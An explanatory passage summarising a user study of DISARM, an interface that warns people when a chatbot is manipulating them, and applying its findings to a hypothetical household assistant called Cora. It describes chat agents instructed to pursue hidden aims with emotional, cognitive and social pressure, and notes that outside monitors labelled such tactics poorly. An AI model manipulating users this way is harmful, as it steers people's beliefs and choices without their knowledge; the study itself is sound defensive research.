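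About half of the participants saw an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM users saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice also identified the pressure in the latest message as emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, every manipulative reply carried a small tag. Clicking the tag highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting the reader, and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary of the whole conversation was available in the corner of the screen.

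Participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Those with the ordinary window moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal, and those with DISARM moved 3.3 points, a reduction of 78%. The DISARM group also trusted the agent's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, against 5.0) and thought its advice more biased. DISARM had less effect on whether they planned to follow the advice, so some people evidently recognise that the agent is pushing them and still intend to go along with it.

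When people learn what an agent is trying to do seems to matter. At the end, the researchers told everybody what the agent had been trying to do. People who had used the ordinary window then rated its advice lower than before, but still higher than the DISARM group did. So if Cora tells Prince on Friday that Monday's question was slanted, she may undo only part of the effect.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. The tags were accurate because they came from the agent itself, which had to choose a tactic and a hidden aim before writing each reply. Nobody will have that information about a real manipulative system. When two of the researchers labelled the tactics in 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately. A language model's labels barely matched theirs, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes it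 doubtful that a separate system could read Cora's questions and reliably flag the leading ones.

Every participant also faced a manipulative agent, so the experiment can't show whether the warnings would make people reject good advice from an honest one. Telling participants that they are being manipulated also gives them a strong hint about how to answer the survey that follows. The study tested all the features together in a single session, so it doesn't show which of them worked or whether people would start to ignore the tags over time. Twelve people who tried an early version mostly ignored a running list of tactics beside the chat, and Smith and colleagues removed it.

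Even though they saw the tags, DISARM users carried on with the conversation without objecting in about 40% of their messages. When they did object, they were about six times as likely to dispute what the agent had said as to question why it was saying it. People who objected more tended to move less towards the agent's goal, but they may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

DISARM exposed a hidden aim, but Cora may not have one, and much of what Prince needs to know is about side effects. A useful notice from her might be "More people choose tidying when I ask it this way, so here is the question again without the word 'mess'." To say this, she has to know how her wording affects answers and be willing to report it. A company could learn the effects by trying several wordings on many households. Her willingness to report them depends on how the company trained her, and a label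 that an agent writes about itself is only as reliable as the agent is honest.
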